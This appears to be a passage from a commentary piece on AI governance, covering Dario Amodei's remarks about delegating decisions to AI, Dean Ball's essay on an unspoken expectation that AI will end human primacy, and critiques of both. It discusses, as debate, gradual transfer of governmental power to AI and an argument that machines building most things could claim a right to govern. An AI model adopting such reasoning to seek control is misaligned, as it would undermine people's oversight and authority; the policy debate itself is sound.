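Amodei's earlier remarks explain some of the confusion. AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, cited a New York Times interview in February in which he favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. It also cited his prediction from late 2024 that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to people as well as to other machines. According to Mills, that prediction was about research laboratories, where AI might take over the professor's role of directing students. She also reported him saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

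Amodei's post addressed one of his previous remarks, cited by Axios, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, although AFP wrote that the post did not address his previous remarks. He replied that he had put Anthropic's future at risk by refusing to let its existing models be used in such weapons. Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Castro that Axios had covered Anthropic's response at length.

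The distinction between tasks and government is sound, but a government's work consists largely of tasks. A health ministry might let AI forecast demand for hospital beds, then allocate the beds, then draft the budget, and eventually decide which treatments to fund. None of these steps may look like a transfer of power. Amodei admits some cases are hard, and says that governments, companies and individuals should each make some of the decisions. It would help to ask at each step whether the ministry could still notice a bad decision, do the work another way and make the change last.

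Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries that competition will lead companies to skip such questions. His essay *The Silent Consensus*, which appears on OpenAI's website but gives his own views, describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation that AI will end human primacy. He accepts that people might benefit enormously if the machines cared about them.

Ball nevertheless thinks people should reject that future. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, the Harvard Salient's critical account of a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, reports his argument that people are entitled to stay in control because they built civilisation. It objects that he doesn't say what is valuable about human control. His argument also weakens as machines build more. In the machine's country, the machine has built most of what people use, so the same reasoning would give it a claim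 to govern.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* accepts Amodei's appeal to democracy but argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that companies have already made that decision for everyone else. The article quotes a September CBS interview in which Amodei said he could imagine a group of elected governments jointly overseeing the technology, but that arranging this would take years.
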